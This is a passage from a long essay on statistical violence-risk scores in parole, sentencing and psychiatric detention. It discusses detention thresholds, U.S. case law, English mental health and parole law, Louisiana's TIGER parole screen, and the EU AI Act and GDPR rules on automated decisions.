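Someone who believes in a right to liberty can object to the whole calculation. A court may not convict an innocent man to prevent a riot, however many people the riot would injure, and detaining a harmless patient to make others safer may seem similar. The formula also doesn't require a crime or an illness, so with a threshold just under 20%, it would permit detaining all 10,000 adults in the earlier city example.

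But people who believe in rights also need a threshold, unless they reject preventive detention entirely. Bottoms and Brownsword allow a "vivid danger" to override a prisoner's right to release, and someone must decide how likely a harm must be to count as vivid. The formula is most useful for setting a minimum. Detention below the threshold does more expected harm than good, which is a reason to oppose it whether or not one believes in rights. Even if a detention meets the threshold, it may still be wrong, because the person may be responsible for his actions and have done nothing to forfeit his liberty.

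### What judges, doctors and patients would accept

Surveys suggest that no agreed figure exists. Monahan and Silver (2003), in *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management*, asked 26 judges how high the risk should be for short-term commitment as a danger to others. As a group, the judges chose 26%, close to the one in four that Cohen and colleagues suggest. Individual judges' answers ranged from 1% to 56%, according to Jellema. The judges had to choose among five risk categories from an earlier study, so 26% is the figure for one category rather than a precise preference.

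People's answers also seem to depend on which mistake could happen to them. In *Constraints on Restraints*, a study of the use of straps and similar devices on psychiatric patients, Scurich and John asked psychiatrists and former patients to compare restraining someone needlessly with failing to restrain someone who needed it. The median former patient considered one needless restraint as bad as 141 failures to restrain, while the median psychiatrist considered one failure as bad as seven needless restraints. Under the simple formula, these answers give thresholds of about 99% for former patients and 12.5% for psychiatrists.

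Members of the public also differ widely in how they weigh violence against commitment. In *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?*, Mossman and Hart asked people to compare being attacked by a man with a knife to spending time in a state psychiatric hospital. The answers varied so much that an average would probably have been misleading.

A legislature can set a numerical threshold without a consensus, as it does with speed limits. Jellema worries that a single number would be too rigid because the stakes differ from case to case, but also accepts that vague words give judges too much freedom. Separate thresholds for different harms and lengths of detention would address both problems. They would also let a hospital or parole board check whether a tool's cut-off corresponds to the legal threshold.

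### Risk and certainty

The threshold for risk is easy to confuse with the *standard of proof*, which is how sure a court must be of its findings. Suppose a well-calibrated tool puts a man's risk of violence at 30% and nobody disputes the facts about him. The court can be almost certain that his risk is about 30%, but it must release him if the law requires a 50% risk to detain him. Now suppose a psychiatrist estimates another man's risk at 60% after a ten-minute interview. That estimate is above the threshold, but the court may have little confidence in it.

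Some American laws have combined a high standard of proof with a modest level of risk. Jellema cites examples that Monahan and Wexler collected in 1978, in which the state had to prove "beyond a reasonable doubt" that a person was "likely" to do substantial harm. Monahan and Wexler took the standard of proof to require solid evidence of the facts that put someone in a risk group, such as age, diagnosis and previous violence.

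The legal scholar Fredrick Vars instead suggests allowing for statistical error in the estimate. Using data from one tool, Vars calculates that a court could be 90% confident that a risk exceeded 50% only if the tool predicted a risk of at least 65%. Given Imrey and Dawid's criticism of margins of error for individuals, the 90% confidence can sensibly apply only to the reoffending rate among people with the same score.

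Slobogin warns that a standard that sets both a level of risk and a level of proof can be a "sleight of hand". Someone who reads that a court found "clear and convincing evidence" of danger may assume that the person was very likely to attack someone, when the court may have found strong evidence of a 25% risk. Judges could avoid this by stating both the risk they found and how sure they were of it.

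### The American cases

Before the late 1960s, American states mostly justified commitment by a person's need for treatment. Monahan (2006) explains in *A Jurisprudence of Risk Assessment* that danger then became the main ground. The Supreme Court later decided a series of cases on what the Constitution requires for commitment.

In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may not simply confine a non-dangerous person who can live safely in freedom, alone or with help from willing family or friends. It did not decide how dangerous someone must be to be confined, or whether a state may confine a harmless person for treatment. Florida had kept Kenneth Donaldson in a state hospital for nearly 15 years after a judge found that he had paranoid schizophrenia, although he had never endangered anyone and the hospital gave him no real treatment. The superintendent refused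 a halfway house's offer to take him in and a friend's four offers to take responsibility for him. Soon after his release, Donaldson found a job in hotel administration.

*Addington v. Texas* (1979) set the standard of proof for involuntary commitment. Frank Addington's mother asked a court to commit him after police arrested him for threatening her. He conceded that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was probably dangerous. The Texas Supreme Court held that the state had to show only that its case was more likely right than wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence, reasoning that a person facing indefinite confinement should not share the risk of error equally with the state.

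Addington wanted the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The court refused, partly because doctors and family could get a mistaken commitment corrected and because someone left untreated also suffers. It also questioned whether a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was mentally ill and likely to be dangerous. Here the court seems to have confused how likely violence must be with how firmly that likelihood must be proved. A state with good data might be able to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a patient's risk of attacking someone is at least 25%, even though nobody could prove to that standard that he will attack.

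The U.S. Supreme Court's *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) concerned a death sentence rather than commitment, but it affected what evidence of danger courts would hear. A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of capital murder and then had to decide whether there was "a probability" that he would commit further violence and remain a threat to society. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him answered hypothetical questions about a man like him. One of them, James Grigson, put the chance of further violence at "one hundred percent and absolute". The jury found that there was such a probability, and Barefoot was sentenced to death.

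In *Barefoot v. Estelle*, the American Psychiatric Association told the U.S. Supreme Court that psychiatrists could not reliably predict violence over the long term. Its best estimate, quoted in the dissent, was that two out of three such predictions were wrong. The majority nevertheless allowed psychiatrists to testify about future violence. It reasoned that courts rely on predictions of behaviour in many other settings, and that defence lawyers could challenge the evidence before the jury. The decision has attracted heavy criticism, including from Perlin (2024) in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*.

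The association's estimate amounts to a positive predictive value of about 33%, higher than the 21% for the invented parole tool. Testimony that about one in three such predictions came true would have been useful to the jury. Grigson's testimony was indefensible because he claimed a certainty that no method could support. Cross-examination is a weak protection against such testimony if jurors trust a confident doctor more than statistics.

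In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Louisiana could not keep Terry Foucha in a psychiatric hospital for being dangerous once he was no longer mentally ill. He was there after a court had found him not guilty of burglary and a firearms offence by reason of insanity. Doctors later reported that he had recovered from his psychosis but had an antisocial personality, and they would not certify that he was safe.

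Five years later, the same court accepted a looser definition of disorder. *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997) concerned Leroy Hendricks, who had repeatedly abused children and was about to leave prison. He admitted that he could not control his urges under stress. Kansas law allowed the commitment of sex offenders with a "mental abnormality" that made them likely to offend again, even if, as Monahan notes, they had no major disorder such as schizophrenia. The court upheld the law, again by five votes to four, and classed the confinement as civil, not as punishment.

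In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the state must prove a person has "serious difficulty" controlling his behaviour. Otherwise the law would not distinguish a dangerous sex offender with a disorder from an ordinary dangerous criminal. Kansas's highest court had required proof that Michael Crane could not control his behaviour at all, which the Supreme Court held was too strict.

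The court set no minimum probability in any of these cases. A state could therefore use a low threshold for risk and still meet the standard of proof in *Addington*.

### Europe, England and Wales

The European Court of Human Rights set out its basic conditions in *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979). Frits Winterwerp had spent years in a Dutch psychiatric hospital without any judge hearing him in person. Under the *Winterwerp* criteria, a state may detain someone as being "of unsound mind" only if:

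- objective medical evidence reliably shows a true mental disorder,
- the disorder is of a kind or degree that warrants compulsory confinement, and
- the disorder persists for as long as the confinement continues.

The court found that Winterwerp's detention met these conditions but that the Netherlands had wrongly denied him a proper court review. The conditions do not mention danger, but in later cases the court accepted that the need to prevent harm to others can justify confinement, and it required authorities to consider less severe measures. A risk score alone would fail the first condition because it is not a diagnosis. The UN disability committee rejects this approach entirely.

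In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 1983 allows a patient to be admitted for assessment only if they have a mental disorder that warrants detention in hospital and need to be detained for their own health or safety or to protect other people. The expected harm does not have to be serious. The Mental Health Act 2025 would require that serious harm may occur unless the patient is detained, and that the patient ought to be detained "given the nature, degree and likelihood of the harm". For a longer admission for treatment, detention must be the only way to provide the necessary treatment, and appropriate treatment must be available.

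The new wording requires clinicians to consider likelihood, which the old test does not mention, and comes close to writing the sliding scale into law. But "may" does not specify how likely the harm must be, so one doctor could decide that a 5% risk of a killing is enough and another could disagree without either misreading the Act. NHS Providers, which represents hospital trusts in England, describes the new threshold as higher and is waiting for a Code of Practice with more guidance.

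These criteria do not appear to be in force yet. The Act became law on 18 December 2025, and a few sections took effect on 18 February 2026. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* describes one change, which allows conditions that amount to a deprivation of liberty in the community for some discharged patients who pose a risk of serious harm to others. The site gives no date for most other changes, and *The Mental Health Act 2025*, by the law firm Hempsons, also lists only limited provisions as in force. A doctor assessing a patient in December 2026 would therefore still use the older test.

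The *Victims and Prisoners Act 2024* changed the parole test. The Parole Board may now release a prisoner only if it is satisfied that there is "no more than a minimal risk" of a further offence that would cause serious harm. The test covers life-sentence prisoners and fixed-term prisoners whose release the board decides. It took effect on 3 February 2025, according to the *Explanatory Note* to the regulations. The Act also lists offences that the board should presume to cause serious harm, and requires it to pay particular attention to protecting the prisoner's victims. English courts had long read the previous test in a similar way, so the change may matter less than the wording suggests.

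| Test | Harm | Likelihood | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, commitment as a danger to others | Serious and physical | "Substantial likelihood" | "Near future" |
| England and Wales, admission for assessment (1983 wording) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| England and Wales, admission for assessment (2025 wording, not in force) | Serious | "May", with likelihood taken into account | Not specified |
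| England and Wales, refusal of parole | An offence causing serious harm | More than "minimal" | Not specified |

A badly tested tool that leaves decision-makers unsure how dangerous someone is could help to free a psychiatric patient in Virginia but keep a prisoner in prison in England. The judge at a Virginia commitment hearing needs clear and convincing proof before ordering detention, whereas the board at an English parole hearing must be satisfied that the prisoner is safe enough before it releases him.

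### What a score could prove

The invented parole tool had a positive predictive value of 21%, and the ward tool's was about 2%. Under the simple formula, acting on a flag is worthwhile only if the harm of unprevented violence is at least the harm of a needless intervention multiplied by the number of wrong flags per correct one. That number is about 4 for the parole tool (270 wrong, 70 correct) and 42 for the ward tool (297 wrong, 7 correct).

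The 21% is just above the 20% threshold, but below the 25% that results from counting detention as a harm to everyone and the 26% that the surveyed judges chose. It is also an average for all 340 flagged prisoners. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, as assumed earlier, a prisoner exactly at the cut-off has a risk of only 10%, because violent and non-violent prisoners are equally likely to have that score. Only about 128 of the 340 would have an individual risk of 20% or more. A court applying a 20% threshold would therefore need the man's own percentage, since a man rated "high" could have only half the required risk.

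On the ward, a 2% risk might justify a brief extra check by a nurse, because an unnecessary check burdens the patient very little. The same risk could hardly justify weeks of detention. If the risk stayed at 2.3% a day for a week, the total would be about 15%. But a patient's risk usually changes within a week, and 15% is below the one in four that Cohen and colleagues suggest for Virginia. If the tool counts shouting as violence, the risk of serious physical harm is even lower.

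Under the English parole test, a 21% risk of serious harm is clearly more than minimal. Even among the prisoners the tool did not flag, 30 of 660, or about 4.5%, would commit a violent offence. If the board read "minimal" strictly, it could refuse to release them too. However, the tool predicts any violent offence, while the parole test concerns serious harm. If one violent offender in ten caused serious harm, the risk would be about 2% in the flagged group and about 0.5% in the unflagged group. The 2% figure is close to the 1.6% average on HMPPS's predictor of serious reoffending. Without an official view on whether 2% is minimal, the board could use the same score to defend either releasing or refusing to release a flagged prisoner.

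A well-calibrated score can be good evidence for one part of a legal test, the probability of a recorded outcome within a stated period. It can also help show that a prediction like Grigson's is exaggerated. The other parts need separate evidence. A Virginia judge would have to hear about recent threats, and a Kansas court would need evidence about the person's self-control. Someone would also need to explain, in both England and Virginia, why treatment at home would not be enough.

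## Whether a score may decide, screen or only advise

Even when a score is good evidence, an institution has to settle how much may depend on it. A score *decides* if it determines the outcome by itself. It *screens* if it keeps some people from reaching the decision-maker, for instance by barring them from a parole hearing. It *advises* if a human decision-maker weighs it with other evidence.

| Role | In parole | On a ward |
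|---|---|---|
| Decides | The prison releases everyone below the cut-off and keeps everyone else | Staff must seclude every flagged patient |
| Screens | Only prisoners below the cut-off get a hearing | Only patients below the cut-off may ask a doctor for leave |
| Advises | The board reads the score along with reports and testimony | A nurse sees the flag and chooses what to do |

A flagged prisoner fares the same under a screen as under a score that decides, because either way he stays in prison and no human considers his case. In the invented prison, a screen at the cut-off would deny hearings to 340 of 1,000 prisoners, 270 of whom would not have been violent. A parole authority could instead release low-scoring prisoners without a hearing and hold hearings for everyone else, so that flagged prisoners would lose nothing.

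### Louisiana's parole screen

Louisiana is the only American state that uses risk scores to automatically bar large parts of its prison population from parole, according to seven experts whom Verite News and ProPublica consulted. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed its tool, TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), with a $1.75 million federal grant under a 2014 programme meant to help states reduce their prison populations. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, says the aim was to find the prisoners most likely to return and give them a great deal of counselling, therapy and job training.

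The state began using TIGER in parole decisions in 2018, and at first it helped people get out. According to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), an older tool with 13 questions had rated most prisoners as medium risk, and almost nobody got parole. TIGER drew on 15 years of records covering more than 100,000 released people and rated most prisoners as low risk. LSU gives its accuracy as at least 80%, against 62% for the older tool, but does not define accuracy. If accuracy means the share of correct predictions, TIGER should be compared with a rule that predicts nobody will return to prison. That rule would be about 58% accurate, since 42% of parolees returned within five years.

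TIGER predicts reoffending in general, not violence specifically. In 2021 its developers were still working on separate predictions for drug, property and violent offences. Most of the factors it uses are static, including the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole revocations, and it doesn't take into account anything a prisoner does in prison to reform himself.

Since 1 August 2024, prisoners in Louisiana have needed a low-risk rating to get parole. Before then, parole generally took a unanimous vote, but two votes on a three-member panel were enough if the prisoner met a list of conditions, including a low-risk rating. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), which Governor Jeff Landry signed in March 2024, made unanimity the rule and turned those conditions into requirements for parole.

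In Louisiana, a moderate TIGER score is enough to rule out parole, but prisoners with a low score must still meet other conditions. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists four: three years without a major disciplinary offence, 100 hours of pre-release classes where the prison offers them, any drug treatment the prisoner needs, and an education or job-skills programme. ProPublica therefore slightly overstates TIGER's role when it calls it the sole measure of parole eligibility.

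When prisoners pass the screen, the board considers their score again at the hearing, but only as advice. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *Parole Decisions* (2024) lists it as one of eight factors, which also include the crime, the prisoner's record and his plans for release. The score can't add much at that stage, because every prisoner who gets a hearing has the same rating.

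### What the screen did

About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, though not all of them would otherwise be eligible for parole. One person rated moderate is Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair and is serving 20 years on drug charges. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his hearing, he learned by letter that his rating had made him ineligible.

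Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating and a similar record, got a hearing in 2021. His warden praised his work on his addiction, and a board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him, and almost four years later he was driving a truck and had not violated his parole. Many people at moderate risk never reoffend, so Allen's success doesn't show that his rating was wrong. But the hearing let the board consider evidence that a list of static factors cannot include, such as his work on his addiction.

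Paroles fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month in the first months under the new law. A later count by ProPublica and Verite News, from January 2026, compares Landry's two years in office with the two years before:

| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Paroled as a share of hearings | 48% | 26% |

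If the board had kept releasing 48% of applicants, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases. On that assumption, fewer hearings explain roughly 515 of the 673 lost releases, and a stricter board explains the other 158. TIGER accounts for only part of the drop in hearings. The state cancelled at least 70 hearings between August and mid-December 2024 because of the score, but the longer period of clean conduct required also excludes people, and the board's director says that many eligible prisoners had already left prison because of reforms in 2017.

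The law's sponsor, State Senator Patrick McMath, defended it by telling a committee that hopeless petitions were taking up the board's time and delaying the prisoners who most deserved release. But the board heard 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. That drop doesn't rule out a backlog, but it makes a shortage of hearing time an odd reason for a permanent bar.

Landry cited public safety, arguing that early release sends unreformed criminals back to their neighbourhoods and insults victims. State figures show that 40.3% of people released at the end of their sentences returned within five years, compared with 22.2% of parolees. The gap is weak evidence that parole itself reduces crime, because boards pick safer people to release. But most of the prisoners the screen excludes will eventually go home without parole supervision, as Alexander will when his sentence ends in about five years.

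The screen applies to a closed group, because a companion law denies parole to people who commit offences on or after 1 August 2024, with a few exceptions (listed by section number in the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024)). *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reports a forecast by the Crime and Justice Institute that the rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion of new prisons. Most of that growth and spending would presumably come from abolishing parole for new offences rather than from the score.

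### Whether the screen is retroactive punishment

The United States Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that Louisiana's screen appears to do this, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence and a prisoner cannot lower his score by behaving well.

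A stricter parole rule does not always count as greater punishment. In *Jackson v. Roche* (2019), a federal court in Louisiana asked whether the change created a sufficient risk of a longer punishment. Clarke's *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation* describes a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, whose decisions bind Louisiana's federal courts. The court held that Texas might have violated the ban on ex post facto laws by requiring two-thirds of the whole board to approve a release that had once needed a simple majority of a panel. But the same court rejected a challenge to Louisiana's changes to commutation, the shortening of a sentence by the governor. According to Prison Legal News' *Fifth Circuit Holds Louisiana Commutation Changes Not Ex Post Facto*, the judges found the harm too speculative, partly because commutation would only have made the prisoner eligible for parole.

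Alexander's case looks closer to the Texas one. He was already eligible and had a hearing date, and about half of the people who had hearings before Landry took office were released. The state could answer that parole was always at the board's discretion and that applicants with moderate scores did worse than average, since some board members refused all of them even before the law changed. To judge that argument, a court would need the old release rate for moderate-risk prisoners, which the state should have. No court appears to have ruled on the question as of early December 2026.

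### Loomis and the limits on advice

The leading American ruling on advisory scores is about sentencing. In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, that put him at high risk of general reoffending, violent reoffending and misconduct before trial. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The judge nevertheless cited "the risk assessment tools" among the reasons for refusing probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record.

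Loomis argued that the use of risk scores in his sentencing denied him due process, meaning fair legal procedure. He objected that he could not check how a secret formula had scored him, that the scores were based on what a group had done, and that they took account of his sex. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that a court may consider a risk score but may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. The trial judge had given independent reasons for the sentence and said that it would have been the same without the scores.

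The court also required written warnings to go with the scores, as ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported at the time. They tell the judge that:

- the company treats the way COMPAS weighs its factors as a trade secret,
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk people,
- some studies suggest that the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk,
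- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need regular re-checking, and
- its makers designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

These are fair points, but they don't help a judge decide how far to discount a score. A judge who learns that a tool "identifies groups" may ignore the tool or go on trusting it. It would be more useful to tell the judge how many of 100 people with this score went on to commit a violent offence.

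Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* to stress that a court may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. This distinction is hard to apply, because a judge who raises a sentence from three years to four because of a score has relied on it for the extra year, while a judge whose sentence doesn't change had little reason to read it. The trial judge's claim to have used the score only to corroborate other findings is also impossible to test, because the judge had already seen it by then. The majority's rule is more workable, since an appeal court can at least check whether the stated reasons would support the sentence without the score.

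### Weaker limits in parole

*Loomis* gives people seeking parole little protection. Its last warning treats parole as a suitable use of COMPAS, and a parole applicant may have no constitutional right to a fair procedure.

In *Coles v. Bisbee* (2018), a Nevada prisoner challenged the parole board's use of the Static-99R, a ten-item actuarial tool for men convicted of sexual offences. The tool had rated him as high risk, and the board refused parole. According to Justia's summary, the Nevada Supreme Court held that the tool met the state law's requirements for assessments and that using it did not violate due process. The court also held that later changes to the parole law were not retroactive punishment, because the prisoner had not shown that they risked keeping him in prison longer. This last holding does not rule out Alexander's claim, because Alexander can point to a hearing that the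 state cancelled.

Tennessee's parole board uses a tool called STRONG-R. Two prisoners alleged that the board treats a moderate or high score as grounds for refusing parole, which would make the score close to a screen. One of them, Terrell Lawrence, said his score had gone from low to high without any new misconduct, back to low on a retest, and then to moderate after a counsellor entered new data. In *Thomas v. Montgomery* (2025), the Sixth Circuit assumed these claims were true and still dismissed the case.

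The court followed a chain of reasoning that the U.S. Supreme Court began in 1979:

1. The Constitution requires a fair procedure only when the state takes away life, liberty or property.
2. A convicted person has no inherent right to release before a valid sentence ends.
3. A state can create such a right by law if it tells its board that it must release people who meet certain conditions.
4. Tennessee's law tells the board when it must refuse parole, and otherwise only that it may grant it.
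5. So these prisoners had no protected interest in parole, and the court could not reach the question of whether the procedure was fair.

The judges disliked the result. They wrote that the prisoners had identified "serious issues" with STRONG-R and that having no chance to correct errors could deny them due process if the right applied. They also reminded the board that state law requires it to consider each prisoner's individual characteristics. The prisoners then asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case, and the state opposed the request in the Office of Tennessee Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), filed in March.

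A psychiatric patient facing commitment has much stronger legal protection than a prisoner seeking parole. Commitment takes away a protected liberty, so the state must always provide a fair procedure and meet the standard of proof in *Addington*. The prisoner's conviction explains why he has less protection against confinement, but it is a poor reason to let a parole board act on a score that may be based on someone else's history.

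### What the EU AI Act bans

European law limits the role of a score through rules on AI systems and rules on personal data. Under the AI Act, the first step is to check whether the tool counts as an AI system, which is debatable for older formulas like those in OASys. If it does, the next step is to check whether the Act bans it.

Article 5(1)(d), in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. *Profiling* means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as likely behaviour. The Act's preamble gives examples of the characteristics covered, including nationality, place of birth, debts and type of car. The ban protects people like the man in the perfect-predictor case, who has no convictions.

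An exception covers systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. A conviction is such a fact. The exception's wording fits a detective investigating a past offence better than a board predicting a future one, but an ordinary parole tool probably doesn't need it, because a board that weighs the score with the prisoner's crimes and conduct does not base its assessment *solely* on profiling.

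A European copy of Louisiana's screen would be harder to defend, and a court could reasonably find that it falls under the ban. Under the preamble, people should not be judged by their predicted behaviour without human assessment, and no human assesses the people TIGER excludes. Defenders could point out that TIGER uses real convictions, but it also uses work history.

### What the EU AI Act regulates

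A tool that is not banned may still be *high-risk*, a class that the Act permits but regulates. The class includes systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending, when the assessment does not rest solely on profiling. The Act defines these authorities to include public bodies responsible for carrying out criminal penalties. This covers parole boards, because deciding when a prisoner leaves prison is part of carrying out the penalty, and the European Commission's draft guidance accordingly puts parole tools in the high-risk class. The Act excludes some listed systems from the class if they perform only minor or preparatory tasks, but never if they profile people, so a prison service could not avoid regulation of a score that profiles prisoners by calling it advisory.

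The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable and representative data, document how it works, keep automatic logs, and test its accuracy. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it, including by understanding its limits, resisting the tendency to over-trust it, and overriding it. A prison service using the system must assign this oversight to staff with the training and authority to do it. Public bodies must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and tell people that it is helping to make decisions about them. The required testing and monitoring ought to catch faults like the OxRec mix-up in the Netherlands.

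These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a European parole authority must obey the ban and the data protection rules but may otherwise use a tool that nobody has tested against the Act's standards.

The Act's categories do not fit a ward model like PRIME well. The ban concerns criminal offences, and a hospital would say that it is predicting clinical incidents, many of which are not crimes. The high-risk list includes emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare, but not restraint or seclusion. A forensic hospital that holds people under a criminal sentence might count as carrying out a penalty, but an ordinary psychiatric ward would not.

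A ward model is more likely to count as high-risk through medical device law. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must check before sale. Software that helps clinicians decide on treatment usually needs this check, so a company selling a ward model to hospitals would probably be covered, though the duties for such products start later, in August 2028. But under certain conditions, EU law lets a hospital build a device for its own patients without the outside check, and such a model arguably falls outside the high-risk class. If staff seclude a patient because of that model, the patient could have less protection under the AI Act than a prisoner seeking parole, even though the patient may have committed no crime.

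### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Data protection law covers some of this gap, because it applies whether or not a tool counts as AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, and the conditions are stricter when the decision uses health data. Prisons and other criminal justice bodies follow a separate directive, which prohibits such decisions when they harm the person, unless a law allows them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. Louisiana's statute would not meet that requirement, because a prisoner with a moderate score has nobody to ask to intervene.

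An institution could try to avoid these rules by having an official sign off on whatever the computer produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection whenever one company produced the score and another made the decision.

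The ruling concerned loans and the GDPR, and the court has not extended it to parole or hospital wards, but the reasoning carries over fairly easily. If a parole board refused nearly everyone with a high score, the scoring would in practice be the decision, whatever the board's policy called it. A flag on a ward that led almost automatically to seclusion would raise the same problem. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 takes a similar approach, treating a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

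A court applying any of these rules would need to know how often people depart from the score and whether they have good reasons.

### How people use scores

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research group, reported in 2021 that prison staff in Catalonia changed RisCanvi's result in only 3.2% of cases. On the Finnish admission ward, staff intervened after nearly every high score. Neither finding proves that staff deferred blindly to the score, because Catalan staff enter the facts themselves and may agree with the result, and Finnish nurses were scoring patients whose irritability they had just seen. Still, a reviewer who almost never disagrees with the score adds little protection, whether the reason is trust, agreement or lack of time.

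Judges have tended to drift away from scores. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) studied a Kentucky law that made judges consider a risk score when deciding on bail. Releases rose slightly at first, and then judges went back to their old habits. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied Virginia, where judges see a risk score when sentencing some offenders. It found that high scorers got longer sentences and low scorers shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient to young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk. Their leniency may have been a mistake about risk or a considered view that the young deserve less punishment, and a risk score cannot show which.

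The best evidence on parole is more encouraging. Berk (2017), in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions and Recidivism*, evaluated forecasts that Pennsylvania's parole board had begun to use. The model predicted whether each prisoner would be arrested for a violent crime, for a non-violent crime, or not at all. The board introduced the forecasts in a way that let Berk compare cases that had one with similar cases that did not. The board released about the same share of prisoners either way, but it released different people, and arrests for both violent and non-violent crime appear to have fallen. Berk had developed the forecasts, and the comparison only approximated a random experiment, so another team should repeat the study. Still, it suggests that a board can benefit from using a model's forecasts as advice while making the decision itself.

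Unlike TIGER, Pennsylvania's forecasts separated violence from other crime. A board that sees only a "moderate risk of reoffending" can't tell whether the person is more likely to shoplift or to attack someone.

An institution can also check whether its overrides are better than chance. In the invented prison, 21% of flagged prisoners would commit a violent offence. If the board overrode 40 flags at random, about 8 of the people it released would do so. If the board can tell which flags are wrong, the number should be clearly lower. Board members could also write down a provisional view before they see the score. Such a record would have helped the Dutch government find out whether OxRec's errors had changed anyone's advice.

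### The case for letting the score decide

The inconsistency of parole boards is a strong argument for giving scores more power. In Louisiana, two board members voted for release in about 21% of cases, while the chair did so nearly twice as often. Panels are chosen at random and one vote is now enough to refuse parole, so a prisoner's chances depend partly on who is on the panel. Tyrone Charles, who had served three decades for an armed robbery he committed at 20, was refused parole because of a single vote, cast by the man who had been police chief when detectives investigated the crime. A formula gives two people with the same facts the same score, and its result isn't affected by a panel member's past involvement in the case.

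Boards also have reason to be too cautious, because newspapers name the board when a parolee kills someone but do not report on harmless people kept in prison. The New York study by Laqueur and Copus is consistent with this. It estimated that the board could have released far more people without adding to violent crime. Louisiana had a similar experience before TIGER. A low score helped Andrew Hundley, who went to prison at 15 for murder, win parole in 2016, and he now runs an organisation that helps other released prisoners.

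A formula is also easier to correct than a board member's hunches, which no one can inspect. Researchers found OxRec's faults by reading its code. The Virginia study suggests that judges sometimes make predictions worse when they depart from a score. If so, a right to human review may reassure flagged people without helping them.

Part of this argument fails because a board that refuses a low-risk prisoner may be correctly applying a law that considers more than risk. Tennessee's board, for example, must refuse parole if release would make the crime seem less serious. Where a legislature requires that judgement, a risk score cannot make it. The argument also depends on the score being sound. A wrong weight in a formula affects everyone scored with it until someone notices, which took seven years in the Netherlands, whereas a biased board member affects only the cases that come before one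 panel.

The rest of the argument is good, but it mostly supports letting *low* scores decide. The New York estimate concerns people whom a model would release and a board would not. It gives no reason to cancel the hearing of a man with a moderate score, as Louisiana did using the same kind of tool. Wrongly denying a hearing is also harder to correct than holding an unnecessary one. An unnecessary hearing takes an hour of the board's time, but a man wrongly screened out may lose years, and nobody will ever discover the mistake because he was never released.

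A parole authority could reasonably presume release for prisoners with low scores who have served the punitive part of their sentence, and require a board to give specific reasons for keeping them in prison. Prisoners with high scores would keep their hearing, at which the board would see the percentage, the outcome it refers to and how often such predictions come true. On a ward, a nurse could respond to a flag by talking to the patient without anyone's approval. Staff could not use the flag as a reason for seclusion until a clinician had seen the patient and found a present danger.

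## Consent, confidentiality and the clinician's conflicting duties

A clinician who sees a patient flagged as a violence risk writes notes about the meeting, and a model may use those notes to produce the patient's next risk score. The patient may have thought the conversation was only for treatment. Doctors usually prevent such misunderstandings by asking for consent, but a detained patient has little freedom to refuse.

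### What valid consent requires

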